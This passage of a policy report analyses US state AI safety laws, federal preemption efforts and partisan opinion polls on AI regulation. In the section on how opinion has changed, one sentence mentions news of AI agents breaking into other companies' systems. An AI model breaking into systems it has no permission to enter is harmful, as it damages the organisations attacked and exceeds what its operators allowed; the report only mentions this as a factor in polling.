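Republican-led states have focused more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. Texas passed its AI law with support from both parties, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public, and it bans anyone from developing AI that encourages people to kill or harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. It doesn't require frontier developers to publish a safety plan.

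Utah already had rules on disclosing the use of AI when Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much closer to California's. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes its three parts: published safety protocols, incident reports, and protection for employees who disclose problems. The White House opposed the bill and Fiefia withdrew it in early 2026, so we don't know how many Republican legislators in Utah would have sided with him. He plans to bring it back in the coming session. In Florida, DeSantis proposed limits on companion chatbots for minors.

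| Measure | Who led it | Vote or outcome | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Two Democratic sponsors | 59 to 7 and 29 to 8 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Two Democratic sponsors | Nearly unanimous in the Senate | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed by a Democratic governor | 110 to 0 and 52 to 5 | The same duties as California, plus independent audits from 2028 |
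| Texas, AI law in force since 2026 | Republican-led legislature | Passed with support from both parties | Disclosure by agencies and health care providers, bans on certain harmful systems |
| Utah, Fiefia's bill | Republican sponsor | Withdrawn in early 2026 | Published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Florida, DeSantis's proposals | Republican governor | Proposed in early 2026 | Limits on companion chatbots for minors |

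The table shows that the parties agree on more than one might expect. Fiefia's bill contains the core of SB 53, and the Texas law restricts what developers may build, which is in one respect more intrusive than requiring them to publish a document. Republican legislators have supported Democrats' frontier safety bills, and at least one has written his own. But by July 2026 only three states had passed a frontier safety law, and Democrats governed all of them.

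Laws against discrimination have done worse than the frontier laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take care that their systems didn't discriminate in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Legislators in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland proposed close copies, all of which died in committee in 2025. Colorado itself replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told Broadband Breakfast that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. This fits the expectation that bills about new dangers keep votes from both parties longer than bills about discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because Colorado's act covered thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, while SB 53 covers a few very large developers.

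### What the counts of bills measure

In the Brookings paper *How different states are approaching AI* (2025), Dawson, Desouza and colleagues counted 260 state AI measures introduced in 2025 up to 27 June. Democrats had introduced 173 and Republicans 84, and only three had sponsors from both parties. On their face, these figures suggest little bipartisan agreement, and the gap per legislator is even wider because Republicans hold more state legislative seats.

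But the count measures who introduces bills, not who votes for them. LegiScan labels SB 53 a "partisan bill" because both its sponsors were Democrats, even though every Republican senator voted for its first version. Legislators often write bills alone or with party colleagues and look for votes later, so the count of three jointly sponsored bills out of 260 reflects how legislators work more than how far they disagree.

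The count also combines very different subjects. The largest group, 53 bills, dealt with sexual images made without consent or showing children, and another 33 dealt with elections. None of those 86 bills had become law by the cutoff, although hardly anyone defends the practices they would ban, so a bill's failure to pass is weak evidence of party conflict. Dawson and colleagues did find a partisan difference in content. Most of the sweeping bills that would impose strict duties on developers or businesses came from Democrats, while Republican-led states often preferred lighter regulation.

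*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up covering 386 bills up to October 2025, found that 38.6% of bills on responsible governance had become law, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills do well because members of both parties like good management of public agencies, but they didn't examine votes to check. Similarly, at the federal level, Trump kept most of Biden's rules for agencies but dropped the duties on developers.

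Even the total depends on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that the firm was tracking 1,093 AI bills in the same year. The ratio between the parties could easily differ in a list four times as long.

### The ten-year moratorium

The fight over preemption began in earnest in May 2025, when House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Members voted on the bill as a whole, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the clause was in it. The Senate strictly limits what budget bills can contain, so Senator Ted Cruz changed the ban so that states enforcing AI rules would lose federal broadband funds.

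Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the compromise because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and moved to delete the whole clause. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

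Senators could oppose the clause for several separate reasons. It would have lasted ten years, put broadband money at risk, and suspended state laws on deepfakes and children along with those on frontier models, with no federal rule to replace them. Even a senator who thought California's approach to frontier models was foolish had good reasons to vote against it, so the result does not show near-unanimous support for AI safety.

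The margin is also misleading, because the vote is evidence of real opposition from only a handful of Republicans. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so Blackburn needed only four Republicans, counting herself, to reach a majority. The other Republicans may have agreed with her, or they may have seen no point in defending an unpopular clause that was about to be removed. Even Cruz voted to delete his own clause once it was clear he had lost.

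Later events support the narrower reading. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, reports that Cruz was calling his plan "not at all dead" by September. Blackburn herself went on to propose a single national rulebook. If Senate Republicans had rejected preemption in principle, their leaders would presumably have dropped the idea. The vote is decent evidence that senators did not want to be seen leaving AI with neither state nor federal rules, but not that they would vote for compulsory audits.

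### The defense bill and Trump's order

House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were seeking support for new preemption language they hoped to attach to the defense bill (the NDAA). The attempt failed in early December, and the bill went ahead without the language.

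Trump then acted alone. His Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, uses federal lawsuits and money to put pressure on states. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*, explains the main steps:

1. The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states.
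2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband program, and other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

The order doesn't suspend any state law, so companies must keep obeying each one until a court blocks it. People on both sides accept this limit on the president's power. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC and campaigns against preemption, wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Neil Chilson, a Republican who favors a national standard, told Broadband Breakfast that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies" (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

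The order still made the president's wishes very clear. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed it, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Hochul, a Democrat, unsurprisingly signed the RAISE Act eight days later. It is more informative that two Republicans also went ahead, DeSantis with his plans and Fiefia with his bill in Utah.

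The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department still had not published its list in May, two months after the deadline, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state rewrote it before any court had ruled. The suits may have sped up the rewrite, but Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, had been uneasy about the act since he signed it, so the administration's pressure was not the only cause.

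In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The argument for preemption mainly concerns discrimination and consumer protection. It would be harder to use against SB 53, because no federal scheme requires frontier developers to do anything that conflicts with SB 53.

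### The proposals of 2026

The White House gave Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Under it, states could not regulate AI development, penalize developers when someone else misuses their product, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep general laws against fraud, laws to protect children and consumers, and control over where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

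The framework partly responds to the 2025 defeat by exempting from preemption several kinds of state law that Republicans had wanted to protect. Chilson called it "an attempt to build a larger tent". House Republican leaders endorsed it quickly, and Blackburn called it a roadmap. The House leaders also planned to put preemption in a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Attaching preemption to a popular cause would make it harder to vote against, but the plan also suggests that the leaders doubted it could pass alone.

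But these exceptions would do little to protect frontier laws. SB 53 regulates how companies develop models. The framework would forbid states to do this, and it proposes no comparable federal duty. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the framework would let the industry be "the Wild West".

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered more in exchange for its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, because it would subject large developers to federal audits. The freeze and most of the new duties would expire together unless Congress renewed them. This gives both sides a reason to renegotiate, but could leave the country with neither a federal rule nor up-to-date state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. July's FRONTIER Act would override state law more narrowly, and Trahan has since shifted to supporting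 a federal floor.

### One national market

Supporters of preemption argue first that following different rules in different states is a burden. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, warned that "50 different state regulatory regimes" could make America lose its lead in AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for computer and communications companies, told a Washington panel on 1 December that some online safety laws make companies check users' ages, while others restrict the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. He said small firms suffer most and may withdraw from some states.

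Another argument for federal preemption, often obscured by the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, is that the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for all the others, because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If that state is California, a voter in Texas has no say in who writes the rule. For risks that cross every border, a decision by Congress is arguably more democratic. The federal government is also the only one with classified information about weapons and hostile states.

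The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier laws than for the consumer laws in Schruers's example. New York amended its law to match California's, and Illinois copied most of the same definitions and thresholds. The strictest duties in all three states apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford a few extra filings. Crowell & Moring says the three states have essentially created a national framework. The industry could fairly answer that Illinois has already added audits and the next state may add something else.

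The argument about China has a similar weakness. A law that kept a model off the market for months might well help a Chinese competitor, but it is hard to see how requiring a company to publish a safety plan would.

### State authority without a federal rule

Most defenders of state laws don't claim that 50 sets of rules would be ideal. Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act, told WXXI News that in many ways AI policy belongs at the federal level, but "the feds are taking their time". When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. Congress has passed no rule for frontier developers, and defenders of state laws argue that overriding the states before it does would leave the public with only the companies' promises.

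They also argue that states can act faster and learn from one another. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Illinois's audit law, which followed California's disclosure law, is a fair example of states learning from one another, although it is too early to say whether either law works. Butler adds that nobody has shown that AI companies cannot comply with the laws already in force. He leads a group that campaigns against preemption, but a company that had found compliance impossible would have good reason to say so publicly.

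Even defenders of local control limit it. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law reserves AI regulation for the state. Legislators in both states evidently preferred a single rule to a patchwork within their own borders. Their position is consistent, because they replaced local rules with a state rule, while the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

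### A ceiling and a floor applied to SB 53

A federal rule could be a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Either way, its effect on SB 53 would depend on how demanding the federal rule is.

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The law does not address risks from models that a company uses only internally. The table compares the effects, assuming that the ceiling covers all rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

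| Duty | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Federal version replaces California's | California's version survives if it is at least as strict |
| Report serious incidents | To the Commerce Department only | Also to California, if its rule is at least as strict |
| Send California summaries of risks from internal use | Ends | Continues |
| Annual audit, which SB 53 lacks | Federal law requires it | Federal law requires it |
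| A future California rule for two audits a year | Forbidden | Allowed |

Californians would gain audits under either version, so a ceiling can increase protection when Congress sets strict rules. But under a ceiling they would lose the information about internal use and the power to respond if the federal rule proved too weak or the Commerce Department did not enforce it. If Congress imposed a ceiling with no federal duties, which is roughly what the moratorium offered, a developer could take down its safety framework immediately.

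A federal floor is also hard to apply when it is unclear which rule is more protective. California keeps incident reports out of its public records. If the federal law required companies' reports to be published with secrets removed, outsiders would learn more, but companies might report less candidly. A lawyer could argue that either rule is more protective, and a court would probably have to decide. Floors work best for requirements that can be counted, such as the number of audits a year or the hours a company has to report an incident.

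The choice also affects bargaining, because a ceiling is the main thing Democrats can offer the industry in return for accepting federal duties. A floor would add new federal rules and leave companies subject to every state's laws, so they would have less reason to support the bill. Some Republicans may oppose it for the same reason.

### Why Republicans disagree with each other

Democrats are fairly united against limiting state laws without setting federal rules, and the June draft divided them mainly over how much state authority to give up in exchange for audits. Republicans are more deeply divided because preemption brings several of the party's commitments into conflict.

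Sacks and Cruz emphasize free enterprise and competition with China, and they see a California law that shapes products across the country as a clear case for federal action. DeSantis and Fiefia emphasize a state's right to govern itself, which conservatives have defended on many other issues. Republican governors also have practical reasons to object to preemption. The Texas law passed with Republican votes, and Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press that the White House framework "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code". The broadband funds that Trump's order threatens are most valuable in rural areas, which mostly vote Republican.

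Blackburn belongs to neither camp. She distrusts large technology companies and wants strong protection for children and for musicians, an important constituency in Tennessee. She resisted preemption when it threatened those protections, but became open to a version that would include them. Republicans like her could probably accept a federal law that overrides state laws, but only if it imposes real duties.

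Republicans may vote against preemption for reasons unrelated to frontier safety, and some who vote for it may want strict federal rules. Votes on preemption are therefore a poor measure of how much either party cares about safety, but the issue could still decide whether a safety law passes. A bill that barred states from exceeding federal rules would lose many Democrats and some defenders of state authority. A bill that set a federal minimum and let states go further would keep them but might lose Republicans like Obernolte, who want a single national standard.

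Fiefia suggested that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, divided responsibility in much the same way. But no federal rule on catastrophic risk exists yet, and Fiefia's own bill would have Utah regulate those risks in the meantime.

Delay also helps the states, because preemption gets harder as more of them pass different laws, as Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, observed in May. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so more such laws are likely in 2027. Utah may be a better test of whether the parties agree. If Fiefia's bill returns and a Republican legislature passes it over the White House's objections, it will be the first frontier safety law that Republicans have written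 and enacted.

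## Opinion polls by party

Republican legislators risk less by voting for a frontier safety law if Republican voters want one. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Republican voters, like most Democrats, want stricter control of AI. But the partisan gap ranges from 1 to 24 points depending on the question, so the wording matters as much as the percentages.

### Aims, priority, means and authority

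The two parties' voters have similar aims for AI policy. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, ten days after Trump called AI risk a hoax. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow's report for the center, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), says Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. A year earlier, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 67% feared consequences people would be unable to control and 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety. Ipsos found this support for regulation across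 the parties.

Republicans and Democrats rank other goals differently. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to call limiting environmental harm highly important. Democrats were also more likely to think AI was developing too fast, at 76% compared with 54% of Republicans and 64% of respondents overall.

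The partisan gap over how to make AI safe depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked in early October 2026 whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI, and 66% wanted more while 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia from 7 to 15 October. Nearly seven in ten said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

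The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that has campaigned for stricter rules. It surveyed 2,830 likely voters online from 17 to 21 January 2026. One question described a bill in Congress that would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release, and included an argument on each side. The institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports that 76% supported the bill and 10% opposed it, with almost no difference between the parties.

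The institute also found that most Democrats thought states should be able to regulate AI even if the federal government does too. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 42% agreeing and 45% preferring that only the federal government regulate it.

The table groups the main questions by the four parts of agreement. The grouping is rough because a question about speed, for example, is also partly about aims. All figures are percentages.

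| Part | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Aims | Worried that AI will take a job in the household | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| Priority | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Priority | Keeping AI from America's enemies comes before developers' freedom to innovate | AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 62 | 78 | 16 |
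| Means | Companies must test the most powerful systems before release | AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 77 | 76 | 1 |
| Means | Compulsory safeguards are better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 85 | 78 | 7 |
| Means | More regulation of AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Means | Government should do more, not leave it to companies | Georgia, October 2026 | 82 | 61 | 21 |
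| Means | Government has done too little | Annenberg, 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Authority | CAISI should have a basis in law | AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 53 | 52 | 1 |
| Authority | States may regulate even if the federal government does | AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| Authority | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 | 36 | 54 | 18 |

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports both Pew surveys, which had 5,023 respondents in June and 3,605 in March. The figures on jobs come from a sample of 4,531 adults and appear in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled over 1,300 adults twice in 2026, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*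 gives its result on whether the government had done enough.

The partisan gap is narrowest when a question names a specific danger or a specific duty for the largest developers, and widest when people have to judge the pace of AI or the government's record. It doesn't widen steadily as questions move from aims to authority. State legislators and local officials showed the opposite pattern, agreeing in general but dividing over particular policies.

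Trump's presidency probably explains part of this difference. In 2026, a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticizing Trump, while one who supports a testing bill doesn't have to think about him. A Democrat can say the government has done too little to express general disapproval of the administration. If this is right, the 24-point gap partly measures party loyalty, and it would shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

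In May 2026, the news story *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that 51% of Harris voters wanted the federal government to handle AI regulation, and only 27% wanted to leave it to the states. Someone who wants minimum federal rules that states can add to could give that answer and also be among the 57% of Democrats who would let states regulate, though the two results seem to conflict. A poll that offers only "federal" or "state" as answers can't detect that view.

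### The margin of error on a 22-point gap

AP-NORC's September poll has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample. In about 95 of 100 samples drawn the same way, the result should fall within 2.9 points of the true figure. The margin is larger for each party's supporters because they are only part of the sample.

A margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people interviewed. A group one-third the size of the sample therefore has a margin about 1.7 times as large. In its poll of April 2026, AP-NORC (2026) published the size and margin of each party's group:

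- The whole sample was 2,596 adults, with a margin of 2.6 points.
- It included 1,198 Democrats, with a margin of 3.8 points.
- It also included 882 Republicans, with a margin of 4.3 points.

If the September sample had the same make-up, it contained about 990 Democrats and 730 Republicans. Scaling up the April margins for the smaller sample gives 4.2 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. (The same scaling gives 2.9 for the whole sample, which matches the published margin.)

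The gap between the parties is less certain than either party's figure, because both could be wrong and in opposite directions. The two errors are independent, so we square them, add them and take the square root:

√(4.2² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.3

The 22-point gap could thus be anywhere from about 16 to 28 points, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The headline margin of three points understates the uncertainty in this gap.

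The Republican figure is less certain. With a margin of error of 4.7 points, the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 59%, so the poll can't establish that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Annenberg's finding that 53% of Republicans think the government has done too little is similarly uncertain. Its first 2026 poll included 519 Republicans, which implies a margin of error between five and six points.

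A poll's margin of error depends on weighting as well as sample size. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population, and this makes the results less precise. AP-NORC's sample of 2,140 people had a margin of 2.9 points, while a purely random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.1. The weighted sample was about as informative as a random sample of 1,140. In AP-NORC's June 2026 poll, the margin for Democrats was 4.1 points, larger than in April, even though the center had interviewed about 500 more of them. It had probably interviewed extra people from some groups and then given each of them less weight.

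The same method gives a margin of error of about six points for any gap between the parties in the AI Policy Institute's January poll. The 15-point gap on state authority is therefore real. On testing, where the measured gap is one point, the parties are probably within about seven points of each other, which is still close.

### How opinion has changed

Pew has asked the same question about concern over AI since 2021, so its figures are the best record of change. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025.

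Democrats' concern about AI was rising and Republicans' was falling when the two reached the same level in 2025, so the equal concern stressed in Pew's headline doesn't show a growing consensus. If both trends continued, Democrats would now be clearly more worried. Navigator's October 2026 poll suggests they are, with 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans more anxious than hopeful about AI. Navigator used different wording, so its figures can't simply extend Pew's series, but the 2025 agreement may already have ended.

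Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their views of AI companies. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two groups viewed these companies similarly in the 2024 Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, but by 2026 Democrats had become much less favorable and Republicans more favorable.

Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI seems to follow whoever holds power. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that Democrats had become more skeptical of that ability than Republicans by February 2026. In Anderson and Bishop's figures, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States. According to Fox News, 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI in early 2026, and that share had hardly changed since 2023, but a poll that reports only a total would miss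 a shift between the parties.

In Navigator's polls, however, the share wanting more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. In the October poll, taken about three weeks after Trump dismissed the danger, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation. In the Georgia poll, taken a little later, 61% of Republicans also supported a larger government role.

These results count against the theory that voters follow their party's leader, but they don't refute it. News of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems in the summer may have raised support among Republicans while Trump's posts lowered it, and a poll shows only the net effect. Many people may also never have seen the posts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, another sign that AI is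 less partisan than most issues. The center suggests that the issue is new and lacks established party lines, which is also what political scientists argue about the early state laws.

### Questions that cost nothing to answer

People can support AI safety in a poll without having to choose between it and other goals. The AP-NORC poll let people rate each goal separately, so a respondent could call human control, jobs, growth and competition with China all extremely important. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would give up.

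Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute's January poll, 62% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems when the only other choice was no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safeguards, only 22% chose the ban. The drop was similar in both parties, from 58% to 20% among Republicans and from 71% to 26% among Democrats.

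Naming a cost in the question can affect poll results just as much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 80% preferred a careful approach that manages risks to the United States, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option had no stated drawback. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2024), a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, asked about developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead, and found opinion divided. The polls were over a year apart, so events may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more.

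Support also falls as a policy gets closer to being implemented. In a later survey published by the same think tank, Public First (2025) found broad support for a range of AI policies in the abstract. When it asked about implementing particular policies now, fewer respondents supported them and more called them bad ideas.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. They showed each respondent pairs of invented policies and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each policy aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

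Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, and Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation. Respondents' placement of themselves on the left or right made no difference to their choices. This is good evidence that people would still favor safety if it meant less innovation. It is weaker evidence about Democrats and Republicans, because the analysis of ideology combined all seven countries, and less innovation is a milder drawback than losing a job or China taking the lead in AI.

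### Polls by groups with a stake

Many of the most quoted polls come from advocacy organizations. Even honest advocates can choose which questions to ask, which arguments to include and which results to announce. The AI Policy Institute released its January results in *New Polling* (2026) alongside a quote from a lobbyist who said "we need AI legislation now". The sample came from battleground House districts, so it doesn't represent the country, although those voters may matter more to Congress.

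The institute's testing question gave both sides, but it made testing more attractive by including tests to make sure that "bad actors" could not turn the systems into weapons, which few people would oppose. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels, while AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg draw theirs at random from the population. A margin of error accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for any difference in views between people who volunteer for online surveys and people who don't.

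Sponsors on the other side can also get results that suit them. In the 2024 ITIF survey, 60% of respondents agreed that government should move cautiously before creating new AI laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Many of them would presumably also have agreed that companies should move cautiously with the technology, because caution appeals to people in both cases.

Still, advocacy polls and independent ones agree on several points. In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* publicized these figures. In 2026, independent pollsters found that 60% to 64% of respondents were worried about AI's pace. Fathom (2025), which promotes oversight of AI by independent bodies, reported that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI and 35% trusted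 the federal government. Fathom had an obvious interest in the first result, but Navigator also found that independent experts were the most trusted regulators, chosen by 48%. Fathom's result for the federal government matches Fox's finding that 63% lacked faith in the government.

The two kinds of poll differ more on the partisan gap. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of one to seven points on compulsory tests and safeguards, while Navigator, the Georgia poll and Annenberg found gaps of 13 to 24 points on regulation in general. The institute's wording may have reduced the gap, or voters may agree more about testing dangerous systems than about "regulation". An independent pollster could check by asking a random sample the institute's question. The Illinois House's unanimous vote for audits makes the second explanation plausible.

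### What people know, and what they mean by regulation

Most people answer these questions without knowing much about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 53% of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it, compared with 51% a year earlier. A year of heavy news coverage had not made people feel better informed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and described public knowledge as "broad, but not deep" in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

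Respondents' limited knowledge is easiest to see in questions about institutions. The AI Policy Institute explained CAISI's work in several sentences before asking whether Congress should write the agency into law. Even so, 28% were unsure, twice the share who were unsure about testing. Most of the 49% who supported the idea had probably never heard of the agency before the poll.

People don't seem to want AI regulation only because AI is unfamiliar, which matters because uninformed support may be easy to change. Navigator found that 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation was higher among people who knew more about AI.

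A more serious problem is that people can mean very different things by "regulation." When Navigator asked people to pick their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy, and 35% effects on society such as fake content. The safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so someone worried about phone scams and someone worried about extinction would have picked the same answer.

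The parties' voters also seem to have different policies in mind when they support more regulation. In Public First's 2025 survey, Trump voters were more likely to support slowing AI research, while Democrats wanted a stronger government safety net. Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll cared more about keeping AI away from hostile countries, and 55% of them supported export controls, compared with 45% of Democrats. The parties differ more on data centers than on any question in the table. In Georgia, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more of them.

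The majorities for regulation therefore can't all be counted as majorities for the FRONTIER Act or similar bills. The best evidence of Republican support for a specific frontier policy is a poll in which 76% of Republicans supported compulsory testing, though its sponsor had a stake in the issue and its sample came from battleground districts. The poll would have to overstate support by more than 25 points for the true figure to fall below half, and no comparison between advocacy and independent polls here shows an error that large. The Republican majorities for regulation in general are smaller, at 61%, but they come from two separate pollsters, one of them working for a newspaper. Republican majorities on the pace of AI and the government's record are too narrow to rely on, and neither side has a Republican majority on state authority.

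### How much voters care

Polls differ widely on how strongly people feel about AI. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI. Navigator's question is harder to answer casually because choosing AI leaves room for only four other issues.

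On this stricter measure, the share who put AI in their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase for any issue that year. This put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living at 61%, jobs at 44% and health care at 41%.

A Fox News poll in May 2026 found more urgency. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. But respondents to this question didn't compare its urgency with that of other issues.

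Democrats seem to care more about AI safety than Republicans do. They are more anxious about AI, more worried about jobs and more likely to think that AI is moving too fast. Republicans also care about safety, but they give more weight to economic growth and competition with China. Neither party's voters have much reason to think that their side will act. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better than the other. In an April Fox News poll that did not offer "neither" as an answer, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which Fox News (2026) considered no clear advantage.

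Most Republican voters would probably disagree with a Republican member of Congress who voted against compulsory AI testing. But roughly four in five Americans don't rank AI among their top five issues, and Republican voters who care about it have little confidence that a Democrat would handle it better. The member would probably lose very few votes, perhaps fewer than by opposing the president.

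## Experiments on arguments and party cues

Most poll questions about AI describe a policy in a sentence or two and rarely include opponents' arguments or politicians' positions. Voters would hear both in a campaign over a real bill. Researchers have imitated parts of such a campaign by giving people arguments or telling them where their party stands. The agreement on AI seems to hold up well against arguments, but experiments on other issues show that a party's endorsement can outweigh nearly everything else about a policy.

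### Arguments for and against

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults online from 30 July to 7 August 2025, shortly after Trump's AI Action Plan came out. Respondents read a briefing, then a proposal, then arguments from alternating sides. They rated how convincing each argument was before saying whether they favored the proposal. Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material beforehand, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

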